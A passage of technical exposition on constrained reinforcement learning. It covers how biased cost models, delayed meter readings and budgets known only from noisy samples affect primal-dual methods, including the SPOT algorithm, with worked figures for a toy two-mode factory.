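A cost computed from a model can be biased, just as a meter reading can. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou calculate risk from beliefs about the state and assume that the probabilities of wear and failure are known. If a model understated risk by 10%, a policy whose computed risk was exactly at the limit would have a true risk about 11% above it.

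### Late readings

A delay has a different effect, because late readings eventually reach the price. If each reading arrives $d$ episodes late, then after $T$ episodes only the last $d$ are missing. For accurate readings and a starting price of zero,

$$W(T) \le \frac{\lambda_{T+1}}{\eta} + d\,g_{\max},$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the largest possible overspend in an episode. A fixed delay therefore adds a fixed amount directly, but it can also make the price swing more widely.

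With $\eta = 0.2$ and a delay of 10 episodes, the two-mode factory runs dirty 15 times before it switches, and its excess reaches 22.5 units instead of 7.5. Readings from those episodes keep arriving after the switch and push the multiplier up to 4.5. The factory then alternates between 21 clean episodes and 15 dirty ones. It earns an average of 7.67 per episode instead of 8, because the multiplier repeatedly hits its floor of zero and some of the budget goes unused. A step size of 0.02 prevents this loss but raises the initial excess to 82.5 units.

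A delay as long as the whole run causes violation proportional to $T$. If the factory makes weekly decisions but reads its meter once a year, the dual variable stays at zero all year, so the factory runs dirty every week and ends the year 78 units over budget.

### A budget known only from samples

The budget itself may also be uncertain. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, give the example of a new drug whose safe dose researchers do not yet know. Their algorithm, SPOT, receives a noisy sample of the limit for each state and action it tries, and averages the samples from a window of recent episodes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error after $n$ samples in the window is at most

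$$\min\Big\{H,\; \sqrt{\frac{4H^2\ln(m|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|HT/\delta)}{n}}\Big\},$$

where $m$ is the number of budgets. SPOT then runs a primal-dual method with either a cautious or an optimistic estimate of the limit. Zuo and He require a utility to stay above a threshold. For a cost budget, the cautious version subtracts the possible error from the estimated budget, like a safety margin, and the optimistic version adds it.

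Both regret and weak violation remain of order $\sqrt T$ because, as with unknown costs, the samples are correct on average, so the estimation error shrinks with every visit. If the two-mode factory observes its budget after each episode with an error of standard deviation 0.5 units, the errors add up to about 100 units over 10,000 episodes, compared with 2,780 for the faulty meter. Auditing the meter accurately every tenth episode would have a similar effect, because the learner could then estimate $\beta$ from a growing number of samples.

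The constants are again large. For the toy factory with one budget, 10,000 episodes and a permitted failure probability of 5%, the error bound falls below the trivial limit of 7 units after 71 visits to the same state and action on the same day of the week. The bound reaches 1 unit after about 3,440 visits.

The error bound compares the estimate with a single average limit, so it does not cover a lasting change in the limit. SPOT's window always contains a fixed share of all episodes so far. If that share is one half and a regulator cuts the budget after 5,000 episodes, the window still contains samples of the old budget until episode 10,000.
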